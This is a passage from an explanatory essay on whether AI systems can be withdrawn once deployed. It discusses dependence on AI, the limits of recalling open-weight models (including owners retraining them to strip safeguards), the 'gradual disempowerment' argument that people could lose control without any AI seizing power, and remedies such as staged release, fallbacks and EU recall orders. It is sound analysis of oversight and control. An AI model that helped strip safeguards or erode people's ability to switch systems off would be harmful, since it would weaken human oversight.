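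A company may also no longer have enough staff to do the work without AI. Suppose an insurer has replaced 40 of its 100 claims handlers with AI and would need six months to hire and train new ones. If it switched the AI off, the remaining staff could handle 60% of new claims, and after six months the backlog would equal about two and a half months' worth of new claims. The insurer might well keep using the AI despite knowing it had a fault.

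### Open-weight models

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled the computers that ran the model. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own copy and ask websites that host the model to do the same, but it can't delete the copies on private computers. The owners of those computers can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

Sebastian Raschka and Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about three months overall and six to seven months in cybersecurity. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind overall. These estimates compare test scores, so a particular dangerous ability could reach open-weight models after a shorter or longer delay.

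The time it takes for open-weight models to match a closed model limits what a developer can achieve by withdrawing the closed one. Suppose a company discovers, four months after release, that its model is very good at breaking into hospitals' computers. If an equally skilled open-weight model appears six or seven months after the closed one, withdrawal prevents this kind of misuse for only two or three months. Hospitals could fix their systems in that time if they acted quickly.

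There are also good arguments for open-weight models. Outside researchers can study them closely, and users don't lose a tool they rely on because a company has changed its plans. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which governments can regulate. An old model also becomes less dangerous as defences improve. These arguments are strongest for models whose worst uses are mild, and much weaker for a model that could help somebody make a pathogen, since a single surviving copy might be enough to provide that help.

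### Gradual disempowerment

Even if people can withdraw any single AI system, they may be unable to reverse the combined effect of thousands. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future in this way, without any AI system seizing power.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. For example, a government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages could lose most of its budget in a general strike. If AI replaces so many workers that these taxes provide only 10%, the government can ignore a strike much more easily.

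Each decision to replace people with AI could be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that keeps human staff loses business to cheaper rivals, and a ministry that insists on human caseworkers has longer queues. These changes also reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and a government that depends on their taxes is likely to listen. By the time people want to reverse course, they may no longer have the income, skills or political influence to do it. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent.

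The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this outcome was plausible if developers could make each system follow its user's intentions at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI where things were heading and have it defend their interests. This would probably help a lot, but the collective action problem would remain. An AI that faithfully serves a company's owner may correctly advise replacing the staff, and people with little money may have weaker AI systems working for them.

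Even if nobody needed their labour, people could also keep control through property and votes, but only if courts, police and officials respected those rights. Pensioners already have political influence without working, but they live in societies that still need most other people, so their example is weak evidence about a society that needs hardly anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through important work, which suggests that people would have time to notice the problem and respond. That is a reasonable hope if the harm is visible, but people may overlook a slow loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government, which would make their prediction easier to test. For now, there is decent evidence that dependence on AI makes it hard to stop using it, but much less evidence that the loss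 of influence would be permanent.

### What makes withdrawal feasible

A developer can make withdrawal easier by releasing a system in stages. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week. If a billion people get the system at once, about 1,000 of them are harmed in the first week. If 1% get it first, about ten are, and the developer may be able to withdraw the system before more people get it. Withdrawal at that stage also disappoints far fewer users who are attached to the system or depend on it. Staged release helps much less with harms that take years to appear, because no company will wait that long.

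A developer that runs its model centrally can switch it off for everyone, unless someone has stolen the parameters. This control also gives the developer power over its customers, which is why the Pentagon insisted on a version of Claude that Anthropic couldn't disable. A customer with such a version needs its own way to shut it down.

Users need a fallback as well. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI to keep in practice, and a software company could test a second supplier's model before it needs one. Competition discourages such precautions, because a company that pays for them has higher costs than rivals that don't. A law can remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to prepare. Since January 2025, for example, EU rules have required banks to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports their critical work.

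A government may also need the power to order a withdrawal when a developer refuses. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order could take effect within hours if the model is centrally hosted. If it is an open-weight model, the order could stop companies from selling or hosting it in Europe, but couldn't prevent people from using it privately or elsewhere. Officials will also hesitate to recall a system that hospitals rely on if the hospitals have no fallback.
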